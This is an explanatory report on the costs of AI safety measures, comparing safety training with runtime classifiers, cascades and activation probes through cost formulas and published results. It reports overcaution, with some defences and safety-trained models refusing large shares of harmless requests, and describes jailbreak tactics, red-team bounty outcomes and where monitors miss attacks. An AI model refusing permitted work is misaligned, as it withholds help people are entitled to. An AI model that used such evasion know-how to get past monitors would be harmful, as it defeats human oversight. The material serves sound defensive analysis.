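# Who Pays for Runtime Safety Checks on AI Models, and How Cost Shapes Their Adoption

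## Fixes made in training and checks made on each query

Companies that build AI models use two broad kinds of measures to reduce the harm people can do with them. A training fix changes the model before release, for instance by teaching it to refuse to help make a nerve agent. A runtime check operates while someone is using the model. For example, a second program might screen every request and answer and block the dangerous ones.

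The company that trains a model, its developer, pays for a training fix mostly once, however many people use the model afterwards. A runtime check needs a little extra computing on every request for as long as the model stays in service, and the developer may not be the one who pays for it. This raises the questions of who bears the recurring cost and whether the answer changes which safety measures companies use.

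### Training, inference and the path of a query

A modern AI model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers run huge quantities of text through the network and adjust the weights whenever its predictions are wrong. The main stage of training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Inference, the use of the finished model, leaves the weights unchanged but requires chip time for every answer.

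Models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Developers usually charge businesses by the token, with different rates for the tokens a customer sends and those the model generates. Some models also generate reasoning that the customer never sees, which OpenAI charges for as output.

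Many people use a developer's own app, such as ChatGPT. Others use the same models through a deployer, a firm that builds a product on a model. For example, an airline might run a customer service chatbot on another company's model. When a passenger types a question, the airline's software adds its own instructions, and perhaps the earlier conversation, and sends everything to the computers that run the model. The answer comes back through the airline's software.

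Those computers may belong to the developer, but they often belong to a cloud host. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres, where they do not interact with OpenAI's services, and filters prompts and answers there in real time. Similarly, developers cannot access the accounts where Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, and whoever runs a copy decides whether to run any checks with it.

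### Safety measures built into the weights

Safety fine-tuning is the most familiar training fix. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and training rewards the kinds of answers they rated well. In adversarial training, developers write or collect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and train the model to handle them properly. Developers can also filter out material that would teach dangerous skills, such as certain virology papers, before the model is trained on it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies this kind of filtering for open-weight models, whose safeguards have to be in the weights because the developer no longer controls the computers that run them.

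None of these methods is reliable against a determined attacker. In early 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The model's training stopped only 14% of them, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Adding runtime checks on requests and answers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 14% doesn't show how the model dealt with ordinary misuse. Still, the drop in successful attacks explains why a developer that has already paid for safety training would also pay for checks on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that Google DeepMind works on monitoring because current training techniques do not make refusals robust enough.

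### Safety measures that run with each query

Most runtime checks are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into allowed and disallowed. An input classifier screens the request and an output classifier screens the answer. Attackers have learned to exploit this separate screening, for example by having the model call chemical reagents food flavourings so that the answer looks innocent by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic built in response, which assesses the answer together with the request. It is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku, one of the company's small models.

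Running a second model over all traffic is expensive, and engineers reduce the expense in two main ways. One is a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, about a tenth of the traffic went on to the second stage. The other is a probe, a very small classifier that works on the model's internal activity. The model already computes that activity to answer the query, so the only added expense is running the probe. Google uses probes in live versions of Gemini.

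Deployers can also add safety text to the prompt. Microsoft's *Safety system messages* includes a sample for a fictional electronics shop, with instructions not to give legal, medical or financial advice and never to produce hateful content. The model has to process this text with every request. Microsoft recommends keeping it short, partly to reduce delay, and warns that hostile prompts can bypass it.

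When a check flags a request, the system can refuse it or fall back to a less capable model. For instance, when the biology classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which could give less help to someone trying to make a weapon. Human review comes last and covers the least traffic, because people are too slow to approve each message in a chat service with millions of users. Microsoft's reviewers read prompts that its automatic monitoring has flagged or that form part of a suspicious pattern.

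### Fixed and marginal cost

A fixed cost does not change with the number of queries served, while marginal cost is the cost of serving one more. In a hypothetical example, a round of safety fine-tuning has a fixed cost of $1 million, and a classifier has a marginal cost of a tenth of a cent per query. If the model serves 100 million queries, the classifier costs $100,000, and the fine-tuning costs $1 million, or one cent per query. At 10 billion queries, the classifier costs $10 million, while the fine-tuning still costs $1 million, or a hundredth of a cent per query.

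Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, write the computing bill of a model developer in a form that makes the distinction easy to see:

cost = (6nd + 2nt) / E

Here, n is the number of weights, d is the number of tokens in the training data, t is the number of tokens sold, and E is the number of calculations that a dollar buys. The training term, 6nd, does not depend on how many tokens are sold, but the inference term, 2nt, rises with each one.

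Hao and Merrill do not discuss safety measures, but their arithmetic extends to them. Fine-tuning the model on s extra tokens adds a one-time cost of 6ns/E. A separate classifier with m weights that processes the same t tokens adds 2mt/E, which grows with sales. Dividing this by the cost of running the model alone, 2nt/E, gives m/n. This ratio is a rough estimate of the overhead, the extra computing that a runtime check needs as a percentage of the computing needed to run the model alone. A classifier a tenth of the model's size has an overhead of about 10%. One as large as the model doubles the total cost, which agrees with Kramár and colleagues' warning about monitoring all traffic with a comparably capable model. Measured overheads differ from this estimate because cascades and probes avoid much of the computation and because chips do not run every model equally efficiently.

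The formula also counts only computing. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI model prices, puts the cost of training at $1 million to $400 million and attributes the marginal cost of inference to chips, memory bandwidth and energy. The marginal cost falls when servers run closer to capacity. Data preparation and staff are additional costs.

Safety training and runtime checks each have both fixed and marginal costs. Developers repeat safety training for each new model, and again for a released model when someone finds a new jailbreak. Runtime checks also have large fixed costs. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When researchers at Amazon then found a way past those safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which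 also flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests.

The biology classifier needed similar work. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting its rules, consulted experts inside and outside the company, prepared new training data, and retrained and tested it. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Probes cost almost nothing to run, but they can be expensive to train. Kramár and colleagues found that training them directly on very long prompts raised the training cost more than tenfold.

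So only part of the cost of a runtime check depends on the number of queries. That part continues for as long as the check runs, and it grows as people use the product more.

### Who can end up paying

The developer pays for fixes made in training and for the computing used by any check run on its own servers. OpenAI regards training as the main protection for GPT-6 Astra, but it also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools, which it says came "with significant compute cost".

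A cloud host that runs a model takes on some of the work of safety checking. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days (except for customers in a special programme), runs automated abuse detection on it, and may have its own staff review what the classifiers flag.

Deployers pay for the tokens in their safety text and for any filters they add themselves. Some also pay for requests that never get an answer. Under Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, customers pay the normal rate for certain kinds of blocked requests, including those the biology classifier stops.

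Runtime checks can raise prices for users and make them wait longer for an answer. They can also produce false positives, which are harmless requests that a check blocks or flags. Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a nurse with an ordinary clinical question could get an answer from a weaker model instead.

A missing check can also harm third parties who never used the model. If a criminal uses an unguarded model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer the consequences.

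The company that first pays for a safety check can often pass part of the cost on to others. Suppose a new classifier costs a developer $10,000 a month in computing. The developer raises its prices and recovers $6,000 from deployers, who raise their own prices and recover $4,000 of that from users. The developer's accounts show a safety cost of $10,000, but the developer bears only $4,000 of it, while deployers bear $2,000 and users bear $4,000. Economists call this final division the incidence of the cost. It does not appear on any invoice, and it depends on how readily buyers would leave and how much competition the sellers face. A developer that fears losing customers might keep its prices unchanged and bear the whole $10,000.

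Third parties take no part in this bargaining. A developer that switches off a classifier saves money on every query, while much of the possible damage falls on people with whom it has no contract. Legal liability and the fear of a scandal can make the developer take some of that damage into account. Where those pressures are weak, the decision to run a check may depend heavily on what it costs the companies that handle the query and how much of that cost they can pass on to their customers.

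## What a runtime check costs per query

A check on live traffic takes computing power, can delay the answer and can block people who meant no harm. Anthropic treated all three as limits on what it could deploy when it designed Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers it announced in February 2025. It has since described how a successor cut the computing cost from almost a quarter of the cost of running the model to about 1%.

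### Computing, delay and false positives

The compute a check uses depends mostly on the length of the text and the size of the model that reads it. Prompts usually account for most of the compute because they can contain whole documents and long conversations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues focused on prompt classifiers in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, partly because input tokens are the vast majority of the tokens a system processes.

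Users notice delay in the wait before the first words appear and in the speed at which the rest arrive. A check on the prompt need not lengthen the first wait, because a small classifier can process the prompt at the same time as the main model. A cascade delays only the few requests that go on to its second stage. Checks on the answer are harder to run without a noticeable delay. The simplest design holds the answer back until the model has finished, which would annoy users who are used to watching the text appear. Anthropic instead trained its output classifier to score the answer after every token, so the text can appear as the model generates it and the system can cut it off partway through. A separate classifier still runs at least one step behind the model, but a probe can produce its score while the model is generating the next token.

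False positives add little to the developer's computing bill, but they can easily outnumber correct alarms because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in every million are real attempts to make a weapon, and a check flags 0.05% of all traffic. The check then flags 500 requests per million, of which at least 490 are harmless.

A developer can reduce one of these costs by accepting more of another. Raising the score at which a classifier blocks a request reduces false positives but lets more attacks through. A larger classifier may be better at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests, but it needs more computing power.

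### The 2025 classifiers

Anthropic's prototype needed too much computing for practical use and refused too many harmless requests, according to the company's announcement of the system. In a test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none of them found one.

The improved version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Its overhead was 23.7%, largely because it ran extra language models on all traffic. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. The rise was not statistically significant.

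Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. The 339 participants who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. Prizes like these are a fixed cost of a runtime check and are not counted in its overhead.

### Reading the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads both together. The older system used a Haiku-sized model for prompts and a smaller one for answers. The exchange classifier used the Haiku-sized model for both, which made it about 50% more expensive.

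The 50% increase applies to the cost of the safeguard, not the whole service. If the older pair of classifiers adds 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the exchange classifier adds about 35.6%.

In return, Anthropic got a stronger defence. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, which is about half the rate. Four attacks on the older system worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours to find on average. Testers found one such attack on the new system, which took 100 hours.

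### The arithmetic of a cascade

Anthropic next put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one. The average cost of checking a query in a two-stage cascade is:

average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second stages, and f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on one query costs 1, the average cost per query is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.433, which is less than half the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that average, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

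The total saving was larger, at 5.4-fold, because Anthropic also changed the models and the software around them. The new second-stage classifier alone cost about a third as much to run as the original exchange classifier. Multiplying the published figures gives a 6.9-fold saving (3 × 2.3), but those figures are approximate, so rounding could explain the gap.

A cascade can tolerate many false alarms from its first stage, because a flagged request only gets a second check. Missed attacks matter much more, because the second stage never checks requests that the first stage lets through. Anthropic therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks it had collected from testers. Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. Experts working outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks,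 though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The formula also shows why Anthropic needed a cheaper first stage to save much more. Even if the first stage passed nothing on, running it would still cost a third as much as running the second stage on everything.

### Why a probe is nearly free

A probe reuses the main model's activations, which are long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks.

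Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how much computation a probe saves, using an open model with 27 billion weights. A probe that reads all of the model's layers needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion calculations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

In Anthropic's final system, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The second stage combines the probe's score with the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination did better in tests than either alone.

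If the first stage costs almost nothing, the average cost is about 0 + 0.055 × 1, or 0.055. The earlier cascade cost 0.433, which is 7.9 times as much and consistent with the reported saving of about eightfold. Combined with the previous 5.4-fold saving, this makes the final system about 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier.

The table compares the four systems. The third column is each relative cost multiplied by the 23.7% overhead of the 2025 system. The other figures come from Cunningham and colleagues.

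| System | Cost of the safeguard (2025 design = 100) | Implied overhead | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

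The implied overhead of 0.8% is close to the estimate of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The two figures are only roughly comparable because overhead depends on the size of the protected model, and the 1% estimate is for Claude Opus 4, a different model from the one with the 23.7% overhead. For a service that spends $1 million a month running its model, the check would cost $237,000 a month at 23.7% overhead and about $10,000 at 1%.

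The fall in refusals is less clear than the fall in computing. Anthropic's reported 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals under the original system in a small sample, while the 0.05% is the share of queries that the new system flagged in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the table, which uses the same measure for all four systems, refusals fell by only about a third from the first system to the last. The final step, from the cascade to the probe, raised them from 0.036% to 0.050%. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so researchers may see more refusals than the average user.

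Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. That is the best result of the four, but the difference between one vulnerability and the cascade's five is too small to show that the probe made the system safer. It does suggest that Anthropic used much less compute while giving up little protection. Cunningham and colleagues say high overhead had limited the original system's practical use. A 1% overhead largely removes that obstacle.

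### Probes and text monitors on an open model

Outsiders cannot recompute Anthropic's overhead, because the company does not publish the size or design of its models. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) makes a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. It tests four probes against two text monitors, which are separate language models that read the conversation.

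In the formulas, L is the number of tokens in the conversation, H is the number of activations per token in the layer the probe reads, and P is the number of weights in the text monitor. The conversations averaged between 425 and 459 tokens, depending on how each monitor splits text into tokens.

| Monitor | How it works | Calculations | Average per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | Scores the final token | 2H | 10,200 |
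| Mean probe | Averages the activations, then scores them | LH + 2H | 2.3 million |
| Rolling probe | Scores every token and takes the highest average over 16 in a row | 2LH + 2L | 4.5 million |
| Attention probe | Learns which tokens to give most weight | 4LH + 5L | 9.1 million |
| Text monitor, 4 billion weights | Reads everything with a second model | 2PL | 3.4 trillion |
| Text monitor, 7 billion weights | Reads everything with a second model | 2PL | 7.0 trillion |

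The smaller text monitor needs about 760,000 times as many calculations as the rolling probe. The main model uses about 28 trillion calculations to process the conversation, and the text monitor adds about 12% to that, which is close to the ratio of the two models' sizes, 4 to 32. The rolling probe adds less than a ten-thousandth of 1%.

The text monitors were somewhat more accurate when given the finished answer. In a test that scored answers as the model generated them, the smaller text monitor caught 95% of harmful answers and the rolling probe caught 91%. The probe raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe answers, compared with 5.8% for the text monitor. There were only 172 safe answers, so those rates represent about 3 and 10 false alarms. All the conversations began with jailbreak attempts, and a check should do better on ordinary traffic.

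The probe loses its advantage when its host model is not already processing the conversation. Guan and colleagues also used their probes to judge answers from two smaller models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights. To get the activations, they had to run each conversation through the 32-billion-weight model, which takes about eight times as much computing as running the smaller text monitor and about 20 times as much as the smallest model had already used on the same text. The probes also became less accurate.

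So probes mainly suit whoever runs the model. An airline that buys answers through a developer's servers receives only text. To use a probe, it would have to run a second model itself, and an ordinary text classifier would probably be cheaper. Each probe also depends on the activations of a particular model, so a developer needs to train a new probe for each new model.

Some designs fall between a probe and a full classifier. In their study of reused computation, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large model to recognise requests about biological weapons. They gave an illustrative overhead of about 4%, which they did not measure. The retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier whose overhead was 25%, and a simple probe did about as well as a separate classifier whose overhead was 2%. These tests used attacks that people had written against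 other defences, so the results could be worse against someone trying to fool the probe itself.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that does more computation on harder prompts. It starts as an ordinary linear probe and stops there if the result is clear either way. Otherwise, it adds a calculation on pairs of activations, then one on groups of three, and so on. On four open models with up to 30 billion weights, stopping early worked about as well as doing every calculation for every prompt, and on average it used only slightly more weights than a linear probe.

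### Classifiers on ordinary processors

A company without access to activations could instead run a classifier simple enough to need no specialised chips. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared five such classifiers, running on ordinary processors, with neural networks running on GPUs, the specialised chips that most AI systems use. All five classifiers look at which words or short strings of characters appear in a prompt and give more weight to the unusual ones, without any deeper analysis of the prompt's meaning.

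They collected about 43,500 prompts from nine public sources, just over half of them jailbreak attempts. In the first test, they trained the classifiers on some prompts from every source and evaluated them on others from the same sources. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The simple classifiers scored 0.96 to 0.97, and the best GPU model, based on Google's Gemma 2B, scored 0.974.

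The fastest simple classifier took 3.4 milliseconds per prompt and cost $0.17 per million prompts. The Gemma model took 48.5 milliseconds per prompt. At that speed, a million prompts take about 13.5 hours, which costs $13.54 on a machine that rents for about a dollar an hour. The true cost difference is probably less than 80-fold, because the estimate assumes that the GPU processes one prompt at a time, although GPUs can process many together. The estimate also uses the rental price of a small machine for the simple classifiers, which ran on a 32-core server in the test.

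In the second test, the classifiers trained on four of the sources and judged prompts from the other five. Every simple classifier scored below 0.43, and the worst scored 0.11. The best caught 27% of the attacks. Since 97% of the prompts in this test were attacks, a program that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.985.

Majhi and colleagues built a cascade that sent a prompt to a GPU model only when a simple classifier had low confidence in its label. This did not fully fix the problem, because the simple classifier labeled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks harmless with high confidence, so they never reached the GPU model. The cascade sent 20% of prompts to the GPU model and scored 0.573, at about half the cost of running the GPU model on every prompt.

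The GPU model in that cascade scored 0.981 when it ran alone, but its other results imply that it flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test. At that rate, it would be unusable as the only check on a popular service.

The simple classifiers also did better on disguised versions of familiar prompts, scoring up to 0.95 while the Gemma model fell to 0.69. They are therefore useful against known attacks and slight variations on them, but a company that relied on them alone would save money and miss new attacks.

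### Tokens, delay and energy

Some defences use the main model as the check, for example by adding instructions to the prompt or asking for several answers. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences of various kinds on six small open models. It measured the tokens, delay and energy that each defence needed on ordinary requests, as well as how often the models refused safe requests and complied with unsafe ones.

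The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The perplexity check is a simple filter that rejects prompts whose wording is statistically unusual. Llama Guard is a separate safety classifier. Self-Defend makes the model check whether a request is harmful before it answers, and SmoothLLM generates answers to several altered copies of the prompt.

| Defence | Tokens read | Tokens generated | Delay (no defence = 1) | Energy (joules) | Ordinary requests refused | Unsafe requests accepted |
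|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 504 | 1.0 | 3,005 | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity check | 77 | 544 | 1.1 | 3,265 | 42.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama Guard | 789 | 502 | 1.0 | 2,988 | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Self-Defend | 214 | 532 | 1.1 | 3,259 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 404 | 3,016 | 6.0 | 17,883 | 1.6% | 7.0% |

SmoothLLM multiplied both delay and energy use by about six. Although Llama Guard increased the number of tokens read almost twelvefold, it barely changed delay or energy use, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to generate them one by one. A defence that adds text for a model to read therefore takes much less time and energy than one that makes the model write more.

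Safety text in the prompt can save energy. A defence called Self-Reminder added about 40 tokens to each prompt, but Llama's answers became shorter and energy use fell by 8%. The share of unsafe requests that Llama accepted fell from 7.5% to 3%. However, its score on a school mathematics test also fell, from 81% to 48%, a loss that would not appear in the deployer's computing bill.

The perplexity check has the same problem with false positives. It blocked more than 40% of ordinary requests on every model, though it used only 9% more energy than no defence. Self-Defend seems a good choice for Llama, but on a Mistral model it refused 68% of ordinary requests while using only 5% more energy. It also cut the share of unsafe requests that the Mistral model accepted from 28% to 1%, a reduction that is easier to achieve when a model refuses most requests.

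Zhang and colleagues warn that the absolute figures depend on the hardware and software, so only the comparisons are likely to carry over to other services. Their safety test used plainly unsafe questions rather than jailbreaks, so it probably understates the value of SmoothLLM, which is designed to stop jailbreaks. This does not affect the sixfold increase in delay and energy, which was measured on ordinary requests.

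## What a training fix costs, and when it is cheaper

The cost of training is fixed, and a training fix adds no separate program to run with each query. But safety training can also make a model less capable, more likely to refuse or wordier, and users experience those losses on every query.

### Computing, data, staff and testing

The computing for a small round of safety fine-tuning costs very little. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. They trained the 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. On eight Nvidia H200 chips, training took 10 minutes when each refusal followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning and 15 minutes when the reasoning was longer. The longer run used 2 chip-hours, which would cost $6 at a hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour.

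More elaborate training costs more. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training rewards the better ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers, so the fixed cost included using another company's model as well as generating the extra answers. Training models with up to 14 billion weights used eight Nvidia H200 chips and at most 3,000 examples. Training a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights used 1,024 Huawei chips and 15,000 examples.

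Some developers go further. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer trained a second model purely for safety, starting from the same pretrained weights as its main model, and then trained the final model to combine the abilities of both.

Staff probably cost more than computing in the smaller projects. At $150 an hour, a researcher costs $6 in less than three minutes. Testing adds to the cost because a developer has to check for side effects as well as harmful answers. Sun and colleagues used 11 public test sets, covering harmful requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A developer can reuse much of the data and many of the tests for its next model, but must repeat the training and testing.

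### Filtering the training data

Filtering happens before the main stage of training, which makes it a much larger job. *Deep Ignorance* filtered biology text out of the data for a model with 6.9 billion weights, using a cascade much like those that check live traffic. The first stage selected the 8.4% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, and a small classifier then checked those documents.

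The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the whole filter used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. About 70% of the filter's computing went to preparing it, mostly to having other models write and label examples for the classifier. A developer could reuse that work. The other 30% went to running the classifier over the training data, which a developer must repeat whenever the data changes.

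The percentage should be smaller for larger models. If a classifier with m weights reads all d tokens of the training data, it needs about 2md calculations. Training a model with n weights on the same data needs about 6nd, a rule that *Deep Ignorance* takes from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), so the classifier adds:

added computing = 2md / 6nd = m / 3n

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a classifier with 224 million weights to remove individual medical tokens, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. By this formula, running the classifier adds about 4% to the computing needed to train their largest model, which has 1.8 billion weights. It would add less than 0.01% for a model with a trillion weights.

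Mistakes in filtering training data are expensive to correct. If a dangerous topic gets through, the developer has to repeat the main stage of training or rely on another safeguard. But the developer can replace a runtime classifier without changing the model.

### Lost capability

Researchers call the loss of ability that safety training causes an alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the term to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes early evidence that training on human ratings made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

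Huang and colleagues named the equivalent loss in reasoning models the "safety tax". The table shows their results for one model, s1.1-32B. The reasoning score is the average of the model's scores on two mathematics tests and a test of PhD-level science.

| Stage of training | Reasoning score | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
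| Then refusals with short, fixed reasoning | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then refusals with longer reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model much safer but erased more than it had gained from reasoning training. One likely reason is that the examples also taught it to think less. The longer refusals lowered its score by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. On a second model, the longer refusals lowered the science test score by just 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%.

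Later work has almost eliminated the loss. Sun and colleagues' method lowered the average score on general tests from 65.5% to 64.8% for a model with 7 billion weights, and slightly raised it for models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion. However, the largest model lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

Their method trains the model on safety and reasoning together. At each step, it calculates g, the change to the weights that would most improve safety, and r, the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of g that would harm reasoning:

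adjusted g = g − (g·r / r·r) × r

g·r measures how far the two changes point in the same direction and is negative when they conflict. When it is zero or positive, g stays unchanged. Without this adjustment and the related choice of reasoning examples, the 7-billion-weight model scored 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test. The extra calculations raise the fixed cost of training to avoid a loss on later queries.

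Filtering also seems to do little damage outside the topic it removes. In *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1% on four general tests, and models trained with four versions of the filter averaged between 55.5% and 57.9%. Rathi and Radford, who removed medicine, found a slight loss in the closely related subject of biology and none in other subjects.

Filtering a topic out of the training data withholds that knowledge from every user. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two medical exams. A company that blocks medical questions with a runtime check can make an exception for a hospital, but it cannot do so if the model never learned the material.

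### Extra refusals and longer answers

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, just as a classifier can block them. Sun and colleagues measured this with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Their starting model refused 4.7% of these prompts. After safety training it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% when the training included examples of harmless requests that the model should answer. Including those examples lowered the average safety score slightly, from 99% to 96%. The prompts are deliberately confusing, so such refusals should be much rarer in ordinary traffic.

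*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. A training method called MUSE raised the model's refusal rate from 9% to 28% on one set of harmless prompts and from 8% to 17% on another. It also slightly lowered the model's scores on general tests.

Training can also lengthen a model's output. Sun and colleagues teach the model to reason about whether a request is dangerous before it responds, including when a suspicious-looking request turns out to be harmless. If the model wrote 50 extra tokens for every 500-token answer, it would generate 10% more text, which could easily cost more than a classifier with a 1% overhead.

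Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how much a related training fix lengthens a model's reasoning. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning harder for a monitor to follow. They then trained it to reason more informatively. On a science test, the second round of training recovered 56% of the lost clarity and added back about a fifth of the tokens saved. On a mathematics test, it recovered only 24% and added back more than a quarter. This training was meant to help monitors, not to make the model deliberate about safety, so Sun and colleagues' method could lengthen reasoning by a quite different amount.

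### The break-even volume

A training fix with a fixed cost of F becomes cheaper than a runtime check once enough people have used the model. If the check costs c per query, its total cost after Q queries is cQ. The two totals are equal when cQ = F, so the break-even volume is:

Q* = F / c

Chen and colleagues compared two training methods with four runtime defences on Llama-3.1-8B. Training took 5.5 hours with MTSA and 4.2 hours with MUSE. SafeEnd, the defence they propose, adds one example of a refusal to the end of the prompt, which takes about 0.05 seconds per query. Their figures for MTSA and SafeEnd give an F of 5.5 × 3,600, or 19,800 seconds, and a Q* of 19,800 / 0.05, or 396,000 queries.

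The table gives the break-even volume for each pair. The last column is the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak on two sets of harmful requests.

| Runtime defence | Extra time per query | Break-even with MTSA | Break-even with MUSE | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEnd: one example refusal | 0.05 s | 396,000 | 302,400 | 2.8% |
| Ten example refusals | 0.3 s | 66,000 | 50,400 | 66.5% |
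| Perplexity check | 0.9 s | 22,000 | 16,800 | 68.3% |
| Writing and ranking five answers | 7.5 s | 2,640 | 2,016 | 63.6% |

These volumes are small for a popular service. A service with 10 million queries a day would reach 396,000 in less than an hour. A small firm with 1,000 queries a day would need 13 months, and it might have moved to another model by then.

The calculation assumes that a second of training costs the same as a second of answering queries. Chen and colleagues do not state what hardware they used for each. If training used eight chips and each query used one, every break-even volume would be eight times as high, or about 3.2 million for MTSA and SafeEnd. Servers also handle many queries at once, so a delay of 0.05 seconds may use less than 0.05 seconds of a chip's time. The delays are for long attack prompts, and a perplexity check should take less time on an ordinary question.

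The calculation also wrongly assumes that both methods give equal protection. Without any defence, 76.7% of attacks succeeded. MTSA reduced that to 33.3% and MUSE to 30.3%. Both did much better than three of the runtime defences, so at high volumes they were safer and cheaper than those three. SafeEnd stopped far more attacks than either, so a company with 10 million queries a day might choose it even though training would cost less. SafeEnd's advantage could shrink against attackers who design their prompts around the added example.

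Two more terms make the formula more realistic. Suppose the runtime check has its own fixed cost, G, and the training fix costs k per query in longer answers, extra refusals and lost capability. Then, if F is greater than G and c is greater than k:

Q* = (F − G) / (c − k)

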